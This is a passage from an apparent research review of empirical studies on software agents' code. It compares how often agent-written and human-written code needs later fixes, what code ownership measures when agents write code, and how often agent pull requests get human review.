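To learn whether agent code fails more often than human code, researchers have to separate repairs from other later changes. Four large studies have tried this. Two found that agent code gets more repairs than human code, and the other two found no added risk.

### Fixes within 30 days of a merge

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether the possible fixes to merged pull requests were real fixes. Two of them labelled 50 pairs and agreed on 45, and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 judged the remaining 4,716. In a later check of the model's decisions, 54 of the 60 pairs it had called fixes were correct. Precision was 90% for both agent and human merges.

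The team cut both groups off at 28 June 2025 to compare them over the same period. Of the 2,012 agent merges, 74 (3.68%) had a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 95 of the 4,063 human merges (2.34%). The team also compared agent and human merges within each of 218 repositories, and the combined odds ratio was 1.62 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

That is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merges. The gap was there from the first day, and half of the fixes came within a week. The true rates are probably higher in both groups, because the method misses fixes that take longer than 30 days, change only other files or are part of a pull request with a different label.

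### Repairs to individual lines

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed lines of code instead of pull requests. They chose 182 active repositories with sustained agent use and covered May 2025 to May 2026, ending ten months after AIDev. They identified agent commits from author names, email addresses and signatures. They then tracked every added line until a later commit changed or deleted it, and classified that commit by purpose.

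Later commits changed agent and human lines at similar rates overall (hazard ratio 1.11, not significant), but for different purposes. Agent lines had more corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts), less reformatting, and fewer changes for releases or build settings. Within 180 days, bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

The paper gives two figures for how much higher corrective maintenance was for agent code, 49% in one place and 46% in another. Both are correct. The first is from a Cox model (hazard ratio 1.49, interval 1.05 to 2.12) and the second is from a Fine-Gray model (1.46, interval 1.02 to 2.08).

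The models differ in how they treat lines that someone has already changed for another reason. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines, feature work replaces 500 of them, and a bug fix then changes 10 of the rest. The Cox model compares the 10 with the 500 lines that were still untouched, which gives 2%. The Fine-Gray model keeps the replaced lines in the denominator, which gives 1%. The Cox figure is closer to how fault-prone the surviving code is, while the Fine-Gray figure is closer to how much of the original code ends up needing repair. In this study the two models give nearly the same estimate, so the choice of model doesn't explain the result. But both intervals start just above 1, so the real difference could be very small.

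Bug fixes make up a small part of all modification, so the overall rate can stay flat while fixes increase. Agent and human lines in AIDev changed at about the same rate in the first two weeks, but the bug fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted had already begun to diverge between the two groups by then. A team that watches only its total two-week churn could easily miss a rise in bug fixes.

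Xia and Miller also looked at whole repositories month by month. When the agent-written share of a repository's code was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. Among commits by people, the increase was about 9%. The model adjusts for the number of commits and for each repository's usual level, but Xia and Miller mention no adjustment for calendar time. Agent code accumulates over time, so anything else that made fixes more common over the same year would produce a similar association.

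### Tracing bugs back to agent commits

Khosravani and Mockus started from bug fixes instead. For each fix made by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the agent's share of these preceding commits by its share of all commits in the project. If an agent made 30% of a project's commits but 10% of the preceding commits, the ratio would be 0.33.

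That was the ratio for Claude Code, while OpenHands and Aider, two open-source agents, had ratios of 0.38 and 0.56. Taken at face value, these ratios mean that agents' commits came before bug fixes much less often than you would expect from how many there were.

This is a rough version of SZZ, since it works on files rather than lines. Khosravani and Mockus compared it with standard line-level SZZ on 357 cases, and the two methods agreed in 99% of them on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change. However, line-level SZZ attributed the earlier change to an agent in only 1.1% of the cases, so always attributing it to a person would have matched about as often. Khosravani and Mockus consider these ratios their weakest evidence on quality, mainly because of the recent commits missing from their archive.

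Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, used standard SZZ on Python projects from AIDev, with pull requests collected up to November 2025. They divided the time between each repository's first and last agent pull request into quarters, then sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each quarter. This gave them 2,275 of each.

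The share that SZZ linked to a later bug was lower for agents in all four quarters, but the difference was significant only in the last (p = 0.021). Four tests at the usual 5% threshold have nearly a one in five chance of producing at least one significant result by luck, so this is little evidence that agents do better.

It's also not strong evidence that they do equally well. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an evaluation in which their SZZ program had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67, so most of the commits it flagged had not introduced the bug. Suppose that 10% of agent pull requests and 6% of human ones introduce a bug. If the program performs as it did in that evaluation and wrongly flags the same share of each group, it would flag about 15% of agent pull requests and 12% of human ones. With fewer than 600 of each in an average quarter, a study would usually fail to detect that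 difference, even though the true rate for agents is two-thirds higher.

### Why the results conflict

| Sign of trouble | Comparison | Follow-up | Agents relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later pull request repairs the change | Human pull requests in the same repositories | 30 days | 1.62 times the odds |
| A corrective commit changes the line | Human lines in the same repositories | Up to 13 months | 1.49 times the rate |
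| A person fixes a bug in a file that an agent was last to edit | The agent's share of all commits | Varies | 0.33 to 0.56 times the expected share |
| SZZ traces a bug fix to the pull request | Human pull requests from the same repositories and quarters | Varies | Similar or lower |

**Which repairs count.** Khosravani and Mockus counted only bug fixes by people, but agents often repair their own work. Imagine a project where an agent makes 30% of the commits and causes 30% of the bugs, so its commits are exactly as risky as anyone else's. People fix 90% of the bugs in human code but only 30% of those in agent code, and the agent fixes the rest. Agent bugs would then account for only 12.5% of the fixes by people:

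(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125

Dividing by the agent's 30% share of commits gives a ratio of 0.42 without any difference in quality. Khosravani and Mockus found about the same ratio.

The study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues may have the opposite problem. They looked for fixes among the pull requests in AIDev, which tries to include every pull request by its five agents but has only a sample of the human ones. The sample must be small. It has 6,618 pull requests, whereas Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected more than 220,000 closed pull requests from 489 Python repositories, only 9,428 of them by agents. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues would miss any fix in a human pull request outside the sample, and people make most of the fixes to human code.

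Suppose that 5% of both agent and human merges need a fix, that people write 90% of the fixes to human merges and 30% of the fixes to agent merges, and that the search covers every agent pull request but only half of the human ones. The search would find fixes for 4.25% of agent merges and 2.75% of human merges. This gap is about as large as the one in the paper, and it comes entirely from the missing pull requests. The real bias depends on how complete the sample is in each repository, which the paper doesn't report. It could be much smaller than in this example, but the odds ratio of 1.62 is less certain than its confidence interval suggests.

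None of the four studies could compare an agent and a person on the same task. Khosravani and Mockus had only the agent's share of each project's commits, with no matched group of human changes. If developers mostly gave an agent new files that few people edited afterwards, its commits would rarely come just before a human bug fix, whatever their quality. Xia and Miller compared lines within the same repository and adjusted for file type, such as source code, tests or documentation, which removes some of this problem.

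Recent code can look too good because its bugs have had less time to appear. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues gave bugs 30 days to appear after every merge, and Xia and Miller used survival analysis, which accounts for differences in follow-up time. Xia and Miller also repeated their overall comparison using only the months when both groups were common, and the gap between the groups hardly changed. The two SZZ studies are less protected against this problem. Agents made most of their commits late in the period that Khosravani and Mockus covered, which could make agent code look too good in that study.

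Mazloomzadeh and colleagues matched agents and humans by quarter, which helps when comparing the two groups. But they found that the rate for agents fell over time, dropping significantly between the second and third quarters, and suggest that better models or more experienced reviewers could explain the decline. A simpler possibility is that bugs in later pull requests had less time to surface.

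To identify fixes, Xia and Miller classified commits mainly by their messages and the types of file they changed, and used a language model for unclear cases. One author checked the classifier by labelling 100 commits by hand, and the agreement was very high (kappa = 0.94). In the study by Rahman and colleagues, two people sorting commits in a similar way reached a kappa of only 0.68. The categories weren't identical, but 0.94 is high enough to suggest that the check was easy.

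Agents may also describe their work differently from humans. Khosravani and Mockus found words such as "fix" in the messages of 55.4% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 41.8% of human commits in the same projects. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made nearly half of the modifications to agent lines. If the difference in wording were purely stylistic, and agents hardly ever modified human lines, about 48.6% of changes to agent lines would look like repairs, compared with 41.8% of changes to human lines. Agent code would then seem to need 16% more repair than it does, which is around a third of the difference Xia and Miller reported. The true effect of style is probably smaller, because some of those commits must be real fixes.

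Rahman and colleagues reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data. They also found no significant difference in overall modification between agent and human code, but whether agent code needed more corrective maintenance depended on the classifier. In their earlier study, the reasons for changes had differed only slightly, and 35.6% of the commits that modified agent code were corrective, compared with 32.5% for human code.

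Agent code from 2025 and early 2026 probably needed somewhat more repair than human code in the same projects. The two studies that found this have better comparison groups and control exposure time better than the two that didn't. The main problem with the SZZ studies is noisy or one-sided counting of bugs, which would tend to hide a difference. But either positive result could become much smaller with better data.

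More repairs also don't necessarily mean more bugs. A bug appears in these counts only if somebody notices it and decides to fix it. If asking an agent for a fix takes two minutes, a team may repair small faults that it would have left alone in human code.

### Differences between agents

An average over several agents may not describe any of them well. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared five agents with a human baseline in AIDev, looking for reverts within 90 days of a merge. The table shows these results beside the verified-fix rates that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found over the agents' full observation period.

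| Author | Verified fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% of 2,049 | 6.1% of 17,756 |
| Cursor | 5.2% of 153 | 11.4% of 946 |
| Devin | 3.7% of 1,519 | 14.5% of 2,185 |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% of 721 | 12.5% of 2,094 |
| Claude Code | 3.2% of 63 | 10.5% of 267 |
| Humans | Not comparable | 11.5% |

Codex does worst on one measure but best on reverts. The odds that its pull requests were reverted were half those for human pull requests, while Devin's odds were 1.31 times the human odds. The other three agents did not differ significantly from humans. Kraishan concludes that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code.

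The revert figures need some caution. Kraishan searched for revert-style messages among all later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most. This appears to include reverts of other people's changes to that file, so a pull request that changed a busy file could register reverts even if nobody reverted the pull request itself. That would explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%, when Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted only about 1% to 2% of human commits in most of their comparisons. Many of the Codex pull requests also come from repositories with no human pull requests in the baseline, so comparing Codex with humans is partly a comparison between repositories.

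How people use Codex might explain its high rate of fixes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that Codex pull requests had far fewer commits and comments than Copilot's. If a Copilot user asks for a correction before merging, it becomes another commit in the same pull request. A Codex user who merges quickly and then asks for the same correction creates a second pull request, which counts as a fix, so the two agents could have different fix rates even if they made the same number of mistakes.

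For Claude Code, the fix rate of 3.2% represents two pull requests. Neither study can rank it.

### Static-analysis warnings

Static analysis can find problems before anyone discovers a bug, but it detects suspicious patterns rather than actual failures. The largest such study of AI code is *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 304,000 AI commits. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues report that 22.7% of the issues that the AI commits introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. The projects had removed the rest, either on purpose or by rewriting the code around them. We can't tell from this share whether agents introduce more issues than people do, or leave them in place for longer.

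Xia and Miller compared agent and human commits by running Semgrep, a program that searches source code for security weaknesses, on the changed files before and after each commit. Agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings per changed line as humans, and 1.51 times as many of the most serious kind. For known vulnerabilities in outside libraries, the corresponding ratios were 1.10 and 1.15.

Kraishan got the opposite result with a simpler method, a list of text patterns for eight kinds of weakness. 2.9% of agent pull requests matched any of these patterns, compared with 4.6% of human ones. For example, agents were less likely to write passwords directly into the code. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for humans, so there was much more code that could match. Per line, the difference between each agent and humans was negligible.

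Kraishan counted pull requests with at least one match, while Xia and Miller counted warnings per line. The results also depend heavily on the tools. An early version of one of Kraishan's patterns flagged ordinary import statements as a security weakness, which inflated that category about 150-fold before Kraishan corrected it. Xia and Miller's results deserve more weight because they used Semgrep, a more developed tool, and adjusted for differences between repositories.

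### Signals at the time of merging

For someone who oversees agents, knowing which changes to check is more useful than knowing the average quality of agent code. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent pull requests that later had a verified fix with those that didn't, using four measures available at merge: the number of commits, the amount of code changed after the first push (churn during review), the number of review items such as comments, and the length of the review.

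The table shows results both pooled across all repositories and within repositories. The paper reports the pooled results as effect sizes, which convert directly to AUCs. An AUC below 0.5 means that pull requests that later needed a fix tended to score lower on the signal.

| Signal | AUC, pooled | Odds ratio for a tenfold increase, within repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.51 | 6.1 |
| Churn after the first push | 0.52 | 1.3 |
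| Review items | 0.38 | 2.4 |
| Time under review | 0.39 | Not significant |

In the pooled data, the number of commits and the amount of churn predict fixes no better than guessing, but within repositories both are associated with fixes. The within-repository model gives each repository its own baseline and adjusts for the number of files in the pull request, so it estimates whether a pull request with more commits than others in the same project is more likely to need a fix.

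The odds ratio of 6.1 is for a tenfold increase in the number of commits, and few pull requests differ by that much. The model adds one to each count before taking logarithms, so a "tenfold" increase from one commit means going to 19. Going from one commit to three is only a twofold increase, which multiplies the odds by about 1.7. If 4% of the one-commit pull requests in a project needed a fix within the month, just under 7% of the three-commit ones would. A reviewer who took a second look at every three-commit pull request would find nothing to fix in about 14 out of 15 of them.

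The odds ratios also make churn look weaker than it is, because churn can range from zero to thousands of lines while the number of commits rarely varies by more than a factor of ten. A pull request with 999 changed lines after the first push is three tenfold steps above one with none, so its odds of a fix would be about 2.2 times as high (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3). Commits still appear to be the better signal, but the paper tested each signal in a separate model, so we don't know whether churn adds any information beyond the number of commits.

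Both signals may reflect how hard the task was. An agent that needs six attempts to satisfy the tests and the reviewer is probably working on something difficult, and the sixth attempt may still have a fault. The finding doesn't mean that splitting work into more commits causes bugs. A team that told its agents to submit one commit per pull request would lose the signal without making the code safer.

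### Why review items change direction

Pull requests that needed fixes had fewer review items than other pull requests when all repositories were pooled, but more when compared within the same repository. Both can be true if projects differ in how much they review and how often they fix things. The invented example below shows how many pull requests later needed a fix in two repositories.

| | Few review items | Many review items |
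|---|---|---|
| Repository A, light review | 54 of 900 (6%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Repository B, heavy review | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Both together | 55 of 1,000 (5.5%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |

In each repository, a pull request with many review items is twice as likely to need a fix as one with few. In the combined row, it is about half as likely, because most of the lightly reviewed pull requests come from Repository A, where fixes are common for other reasons.

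The mix of agents probably contributes to the reversal. Codex pull requests get few comments and have the highest rate of verified fixes, while Copilot's get many comments and have a lower rate. Pooling the two agents' pull requests makes a lack of comments look like a warning sign, even if it mostly means that Codex wrote the pull request.

Within a project, reviewers presumably write more about changes that worry them, so a long discussion can indicate a risky change even if it also removed several bugs. The number of comments is therefore a poor measure of how well review works. It is also harder to use as a risk signal, because the same number can indicate opposite things depending on whether a manager compares projects or changes within one project. McIntosh and colleagues found that components with little discussion had more bugs, but they compared components rather than individual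 changes, so their finding doesn't contradict a link between long discussions and risky changes.

### Whether the signal is in the code or its history

Because the pooled differences were so small, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues suggest that the useful signal may be in the code itself rather than in the merge record. They cite the first version of *Will It Survive?*, in which a model that read the changed code predicted later modification with an AUC of 0.671. The revised version weakens this argument because Rahman and colleagues found that a simple model using a file's size and recent changes did better than the models that read the file's code. Finding a bug still requires reading the code, but the revision no longer supports the idea that code is more useful than history for deciding where to look.

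Neither version settles the matter, because both predict modification rather than repair. None of the four signals that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tested describes the file before the agent changed it. They recorded how much work the pull request took, but not how often the file had changed in the previous three months, how many bugs it had had or how many people had worked on it. These measurements predicted bugs best in human code. The data to test them on verified fixes already exist, but they include only 203 fixed agent pull requests, spread over many repositories, so such a test could detect only fairly strong relationships.

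The low rate of fixes limits how useful simpler warning signs can be. *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that 63.2% of AI-generated pull requests change code without updating the documentation. Even if these included every pull request that later needed a fix, only about 7% of them would need one, compared with 4.5% of all agent merges. A useful signal has to identify a small group of changes with a much higher risk than the rest, and so far only the number of commits has come close to doing that for agent code.

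## What ownership measures when an agent writes the code

Computing ownership for agent code means first deciding who the author is. In the earlier example, Ana made 28 of the 40 commits to a file, Ben made 11 and Chi made 1. Suppose that an agent wrote 24 of the 28 commits in Ana's name. We could count the commits in at least three ways:

| Method | Largest contributor | Ownership | Minor contributors |
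|---|---|---|---|
| Count whoever committed the code | Ana | 70% (28 of 40) | Chi |
| Count the agent as an author | The agent | 60% (24 of 40) | Chi |
| Leave out the agent's commits | Ben | 69% (11 of 16) | None |

The percentage hardly changes, but the owner is different each time. Chi stops being a minor contributor in the last row because her single commit is now 6% of the total.

Counting the agent as an author also means deciding what counts as the same agent. If its maker replaced the model halfway through and we counted the two versions separately, each would have 12 commits and ownership would fall to 30%. An agent's default settings often determine how its work is counted, because if the agent leaves no marker, its work looks like Ana's.

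### Wheeler's argument

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that no way of counting can solve this problem. His main targets are measures that estimate who understands a system from who wrote it. The best known is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would cripple a project. His argument has five steps:

1. These measures treat a developer's commits to a piece of code as evidence that the developer understands it.
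2. This was reasonable while people wrote the code, because writing anything complicated usually meant working out what it should do and why. Developers sometimes pasted code they didn't understand, or forgot what they had written, but these were exceptions.
3. Merging an agent's code doesn't require that work. The developer may have studied the code, skimmed it or not read it at all, and the authorship record can look the same in all three cases.
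4. Reweighting the record can't fix this. We could subtract the agent's lines or discount quick merges, but any resulting score would still be compatible with full, partial or no understanding.
5. A replacement therefore has to measure understanding directly, for example by asking developers to predict how the system will handle a new input.

Wheeler doesn't claim that people understand AI-generated code badly, only that authorship can't tell us whether they do.

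The fourth step is the weakest. Even in 2010, someone could have a high ownership score without understanding the code, since they might have pasted all of it. The score was still informative because owners usually understood their code better than other people did. To show that authorship has become uninformative, Wheeler would need evidence that people who merge agent code understand it no better than people who have never worked on it. He also says that weighting by review depth can't repair the measure, but review depth adds information about what someone read, so it could recover part of what the commit count has lost.

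### How well people know code that AI wrote for them

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted errors in the participant's two solutions and in a prepared solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them. Participants didn't know this test was coming.

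| Code | Planted errors found | Seconds per error found (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 |
| Written with the model | 80.0% | 41.6 |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 |

Participants did best on code they had written by hand, but they knew the code they had produced with the model much better than unseen code. Working with the model gave them 61% of the advantage of writing by hand when measured by errors found, and 83% when measured by time.

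These figures probably overstate how well people understand code written by agents. The participants had just spent an average of 14.5 minutes prompting, pasting and testing a single method, far more attention per line than most people give a large agent pull request. Participants who relied heavily on the model and engaged little with the task understood significantly less. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 54 students by Balepur and colleagues, in which those who built a website with a coding agent knew their own code substantially less well than those who used a chatbot.

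The best evidence for Wheeler's view comes from a university course in which students built whole applications with agents. In *Is This Code Mine?*, Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro (2026) gave 18 pairs of students a week to produce at least 100,000 lines each, then surveyed 33 of the students. These students had read a median of 30% of the generated code before committing it, and 58% said they couldn't explain it to a colleague. A student's share of the team's commits correlated at only 0.11 with how well they said they knew the code. None of the paper's other repository measures correlated significantly with that rating either.

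With 33 students, a correlation of 0.11 is compatible with anything from about −0.24 to 0.44, so a moderate relationship could still exist. The size target and the deadline also encouraged students to commit code without reading it. But the share of the generated code that students said they had read correlated with their knowledge of it (0.35). This supports Wheeler's claim that commits are weak evidence of understanding when people delegate most of the writing, but it also suggests that measuring how much people read, which Git doesn't record, could recover some of the missing information.

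### Whether ownership can still predict bugs

Ownership could still predict bugs even if it no longer measures understanding. Bird and colleagues tested their ownership measures against failures in Windows and found a correlation. They attributed it to understanding, but the correlation doesn't depend on that explanation being right.

Other explanations, such as coordination problems, could still apply to agent code. The number of people who request changes to a component could then predict bugs, as the number of developers did in the open-source projects that Foucault and colleagues studied. But if one agent makes all the changes and checks each against the rest of the code, the number of people may no longer predict bugs.

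Xia and Miller came closest to testing whether ownership still predicts bugs when an agent writes the code. Across 177 projects, they found that the number of human contributors had no detectable effect on how much sooner developers changed agent lines than human lines. But a project's total number of contributors is a poor substitute for the ownership of each file, and the study counted every kind of modification, not just bug fixes. The studies of fixes to agent code didn't test ownership, so the question remains open.

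Wheeler expects a good measure of understanding to predict how well teams resolve incidents in systems built largely with AI, and he expects the truck factor not to. Systems with a healthy truck factor but little understanding should have longer resolution times, more escalations and more failed first fixes when something new goes wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested this. Wheeler says nobody can run the experiment until there is a measure of understanding that works for whole systems and teams. But he says he would be wrong if the truck factor predicted incident resolution in AI-heavy systems as well as it did before agents. Researchers could check that now by comparing truck factors and incident records with a baseline from before agents.

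The result might be hard to interpret. If agents become good at diagnosing incidents, a team that doesn't understand its own system may still recover quickly. The truck factor would then stop predicting incident resolution, as Wheeler expects, but a measure of understanding might stop predicting it too.

### Who fixes and maintains agent code

Human owners traditionally repair much of their own code, and agents seem to do the same. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined 263 verified fixes to merged agent work and found that the agent behind the original pull request opened 69.6% of them, humans 27.4% and other agents 3.0%. Codex opened 59% of the fixes to its own work, Devin 73% and Copilot 95%.

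Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* They followed 508 agent-created files in 100 repositories for at least six months. Humans made 83% of the 1,543 later commits, compared with 93% of later commits to comparable human-created files.

Both results can be true because fixes are a small part of maintenance. Only 181 of the 1,543 commits were bug fixes, while many of the rest added features or reorganised the code. Agents made 259 of the commits. If they had made 69.6% of the fixes, that would be 126 commits, and their other 133 would be only about 10% of the 1,362 commits that weren't fixes.

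That calculation shows only that the two figures are compatible. Rahman and colleagues investigated the apparent conflict in their own data and found that humans made 87.7% of the commits that modified agent lines. Agents opened 25.5% of the follow-up pull requests merged within 30 days on Devin's code, compared with 13.3% on the supervised agents' code. But agents showed little sign of specialising in fixes. When language models classified the commits, bug fixes made up a smaller share of agents' changes to Devin's code than of people's changes to it.

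The 69.6% is probably too high, because Takerngsaksiri and colleagues could search only a sample of the human pull requests. The same agent's true share would be about 55% if the sample included half of the human fixes, and 33% if it included a fifth. Xia and Miller, who searched complete project histories, found that agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines. They counted lines, so a few large fixes could strongly affect that figure.

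The estimates of the human share of maintenance may also be too high. Sawada and colleagues identified agents only by the names of their bot accounts, so commits that Claude Code made under a developer's name counted as human. When Rahman and colleagues also used co-author lines to identify agents, the human share in their data fell from 87.7% to 83.7%. People probably still do most of the maintenance on agent-written code, but it is unclear whether agents do a larger share of the bug fixing than of other maintenance. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of all changes to agent-written lines, about the same as their share of the bug fixes.

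An agent that fixes its own code may be doing so because someone asked it to, rather than looking after the code as a human owner would. In the interview study *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), some teams merged working code before they understood it and later gave the bugs back to the AI. Rahman and colleagues examined 20 cases in which Devin changed its own code, and 14 continued the original work, for example by finishing a feature or making the next in a series of similar changes. Only 6 of 20 Copilot cases did.

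Each time an agent fixes its own mistake, it makes another commit, so the code appears to have a stronger owner. Leaving bug-fixing commits out of the ownership calculation, as Greiler and colleagues did, would be a sensible precaution.

Pan and Zhang (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents sequences of three maintenance tasks from real Python projects. They ran each later task twice, starting once from the developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. Agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on average when they built on their own changes, and it was lower for all ten combinations of coding system and model. This doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity, since the developers' code may simply have been better, but any advantage an owner gets from having written the code was too small to make up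 the difference.

### Feeling responsible for agent code

Ownership might also reduce bugs because people take more care with code that feels like theirs. Using AI can weaken that feeling. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of their submitted code their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI.

People's sense of responsibility for code seems to last longer than their sense of owning it. According to a summary in *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026), the 30 participants in *Whose Code Is It?* (Seo, Deldari and Mentis, 2026) felt less possession of code as AI contributed more, but their willingness to accept accountability for code in production stayed fairly stable. The four practitioners in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) also hold humans responsible for the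 outcome, although one says he no longer reads most of the code.

People can feel responsible for code they can't repair themselves. In Pinto and colleagues' class, 17 of the 33 students felt responsible for defects in their application, but six of those 17 couldn't modify it without the agent. Within pairs, the student with more commits usually felt more ownership of the code but didn't report knowing it significantly better. Commit counts may therefore still help a team decide whom to ask about a bug, even if that person needs the agent's help to answer.

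### Possible replacements

A new measure could be based on who requested the change, who reviewed it, the agent's past performance or a direct test of understanding. The table shows what each might capture and whether researchers have tested it against defects.

| Candidate | What it might capture | Tested against defects |
|---|---|---|
| Person who requested the change | Knowledge of what the code is for | No known test |
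| Human reviewer | Knowledge gained by reading the code | In human code, but no known test in agent code |
| Agent and model version | How often its earlier changes failed | Only comparisons between whole products |
| Direct test of understanding | Whether anyone can explain and repair the code | No known test |

Agent commits could be credited to **the requester**, the person who asked for them. If Ben had requested 10 of the 24 agent commits in Ana's name, this would give him 21 of the 40 commits and make him the owner, with 52.5%. He might know best why the code exists, but he may never have read it. In the class that Pinto and colleagues studied, students who credited themselves with more of the ideas felt more ownership, but they didn't report knowing the code significantly better. Repositories also don't always identify the requester. One pair's ten commits all named Codex as the author,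 and nothing showed which student had directed it.

Ownership can also be measured by who reviewed the code. Thongtanunam and colleagues' study of Qt and OpenStack linked reviewers' expertise to bugs in human-written code. Counting reviewers as owners makes even more sense if people now learn what is in the code mainly by reading it. But an approval doesn't show how much the reviewer read, so this measure could have the same weakness as counting merges.

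Kainan and Hershman propose attaching a signed record to each commit, linking the commit to the agent sessions behind it. The record must name the software the agent ran in and an accountable person, but naming the model and the reviewers is optional. Their paper describes the design but doesn't report any use of it or test it against bugs. A signature can show that nobody altered the record afterwards, but not that its contents are true.

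Storing the records outside the repository would make them harder to falsify. In Pinto and colleagues' class, one team rewrote its Git history so that its specifications appeared to predate the code, but GitHub's separate activity log revealed the rewrite.

Good records would let a team calculate how often each agent version's changes needed a fix, much as Meta keeps records by the source of a change. Small teams would rarely have enough data. If 4.5% of one version's merges need a fix within a month and 6% of another's do, a team would need about 3,500 merges from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and by then both versions might be obsolete. Pooling data across companies would help, but the agents would be doing different work at each company.

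Practitioners quoted in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) suggest regular audits of how well teams understand their code. An auditor could plant a few errors in a copy of an important file and ask its supposed owner to find them, as Oertel and colleagues did. Testing every file this way would take too long, and people could prepare for the test without keeping up their knowledge afterwards.

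Asking developers to rate their own understanding would take much less effort. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a five-point self-rating was associated with about 20% less time per planted error. The participants had no reason to exaggerate, but a developer might if a low rating could block a release. A team could collect the ratings privately at merge time and later compare them with bug reports to see whether they predict anything that commit counts don't.

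## What review coverage measures when agents write and review code

Suppose Ana asks an agent to add a student discount to the shop. The agent opens a pull request, a review bot comments on two lines, the agent changes them, and Ana merges the pull request after a quick look. If bots count as reviewers, the change was reviewed. If only people count, the answer depends on whether Ana is treated as the reviewer or the author. If the reviewer has to be a second person, the change counts as unreviewed.

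Some of this ambiguity predates coding agents, since McIntosh and colleagues' measure of coverage counted changes as reviewed even when only their author had approved them. But the ambiguity matters much more when an agent can be the author, the reviewer or both.

### Whether the person who prompted the agent counts

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies what developers write about code review in blogs and on Reddit. The researchers also collected the pull requests of 2,860 public GitHub repositories that each had at least one agent pull request and one human pull request between May and November 2025. They sorted each repository's merged pull requests by which people had taken part in the review, then averaged the shares across repositories.

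| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who prompted the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Projects merged agent and human pull requests without any human review about equally often. Whether agent pull requests received independent review less often depends on who counts as the author. If the person who prompted the agent counts as the author, 25.4% of agent pull requests had an independent human review, compared with 48.0% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author, the person who prompted it counts as an independent reviewer, and the agent figure rises to 65.5%.

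Both definitions are partly right, because people who prompt agents can check the agent's coding with fresh eyes but not their own understanding of the task. Suppose Ana asks for free shipping on orders "over 50 euros", although the shop's policy is 50 euros or more. The agent writes `total > 50`, and Ana approves it because it matches her request. Chi, who knows the policy, might have noticed the mistake. But if Ana had described the policy correctly and the agent had left out the equals sign, she could have caught the error as easily as Chi, since she didn't write the line.

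The stricter definition is safer for measuring coverage because someone can take part in a discussion without reading the code. If Ana commented only to tell the agent to rerun the tests, she would still appear in the table's second row.

In a comparison within 1,553 projects, agent pull requests were still significantly more likely to have only their author or prompter in the discussion, so the difference isn't caused by agents working in projects with looser review habits. But some of these changes may have had a second reviewer in person, which GitHub doesn't record. The sample also includes only projects that use agents, so it can't show how review is changing on GitHub as a whole.

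### Why the trend depends on the average

The 34.5% covers the whole period and gives a project with five agent pull requests as much weight as one with 5,000. Agarwal and colleagues also pooled all the pull requests. By that measure, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review in mid-2025, but about 12% had none by February 2026. The share for human-written pull requests stayed at about 14%. In the median project, the share was close to zero for both agent and human pull requests in every month.

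An example shows how these figures can all be correct. Suppose six projects merge 100 agent pull requests each and review them all. Three small projects merge 20 each and review none, and one large project merges 1,000 and leaves 100 unreviewed. The mean unreviewed share across projects is 31% and the median is 0%, but just under 10% of all the merged pull requests are unreviewed.

The pooled trend suggests that many projects first merged agent work unchecked and later treated it more like human work. However, much of the improvement seems to come from the people who prompted the agents. Among agent pull requests with some human review, the share that only the prompter had looked at fell much less. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent work and commented less over time. Projects may be reviewing more of their agents'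 changes, but less closely.

Teams also choose what to leave unreviewed. In projects that sometimes skipped review, 69% of agent pull requests for tests had no human review, compared with 41% of those that reorganised code and 25% of bug fixes. For pull requests written by humans, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. If teams mainly review changes that look dangerous, unreviewed changes will be safer on average, and a simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed changes will underestimate how much review helps.

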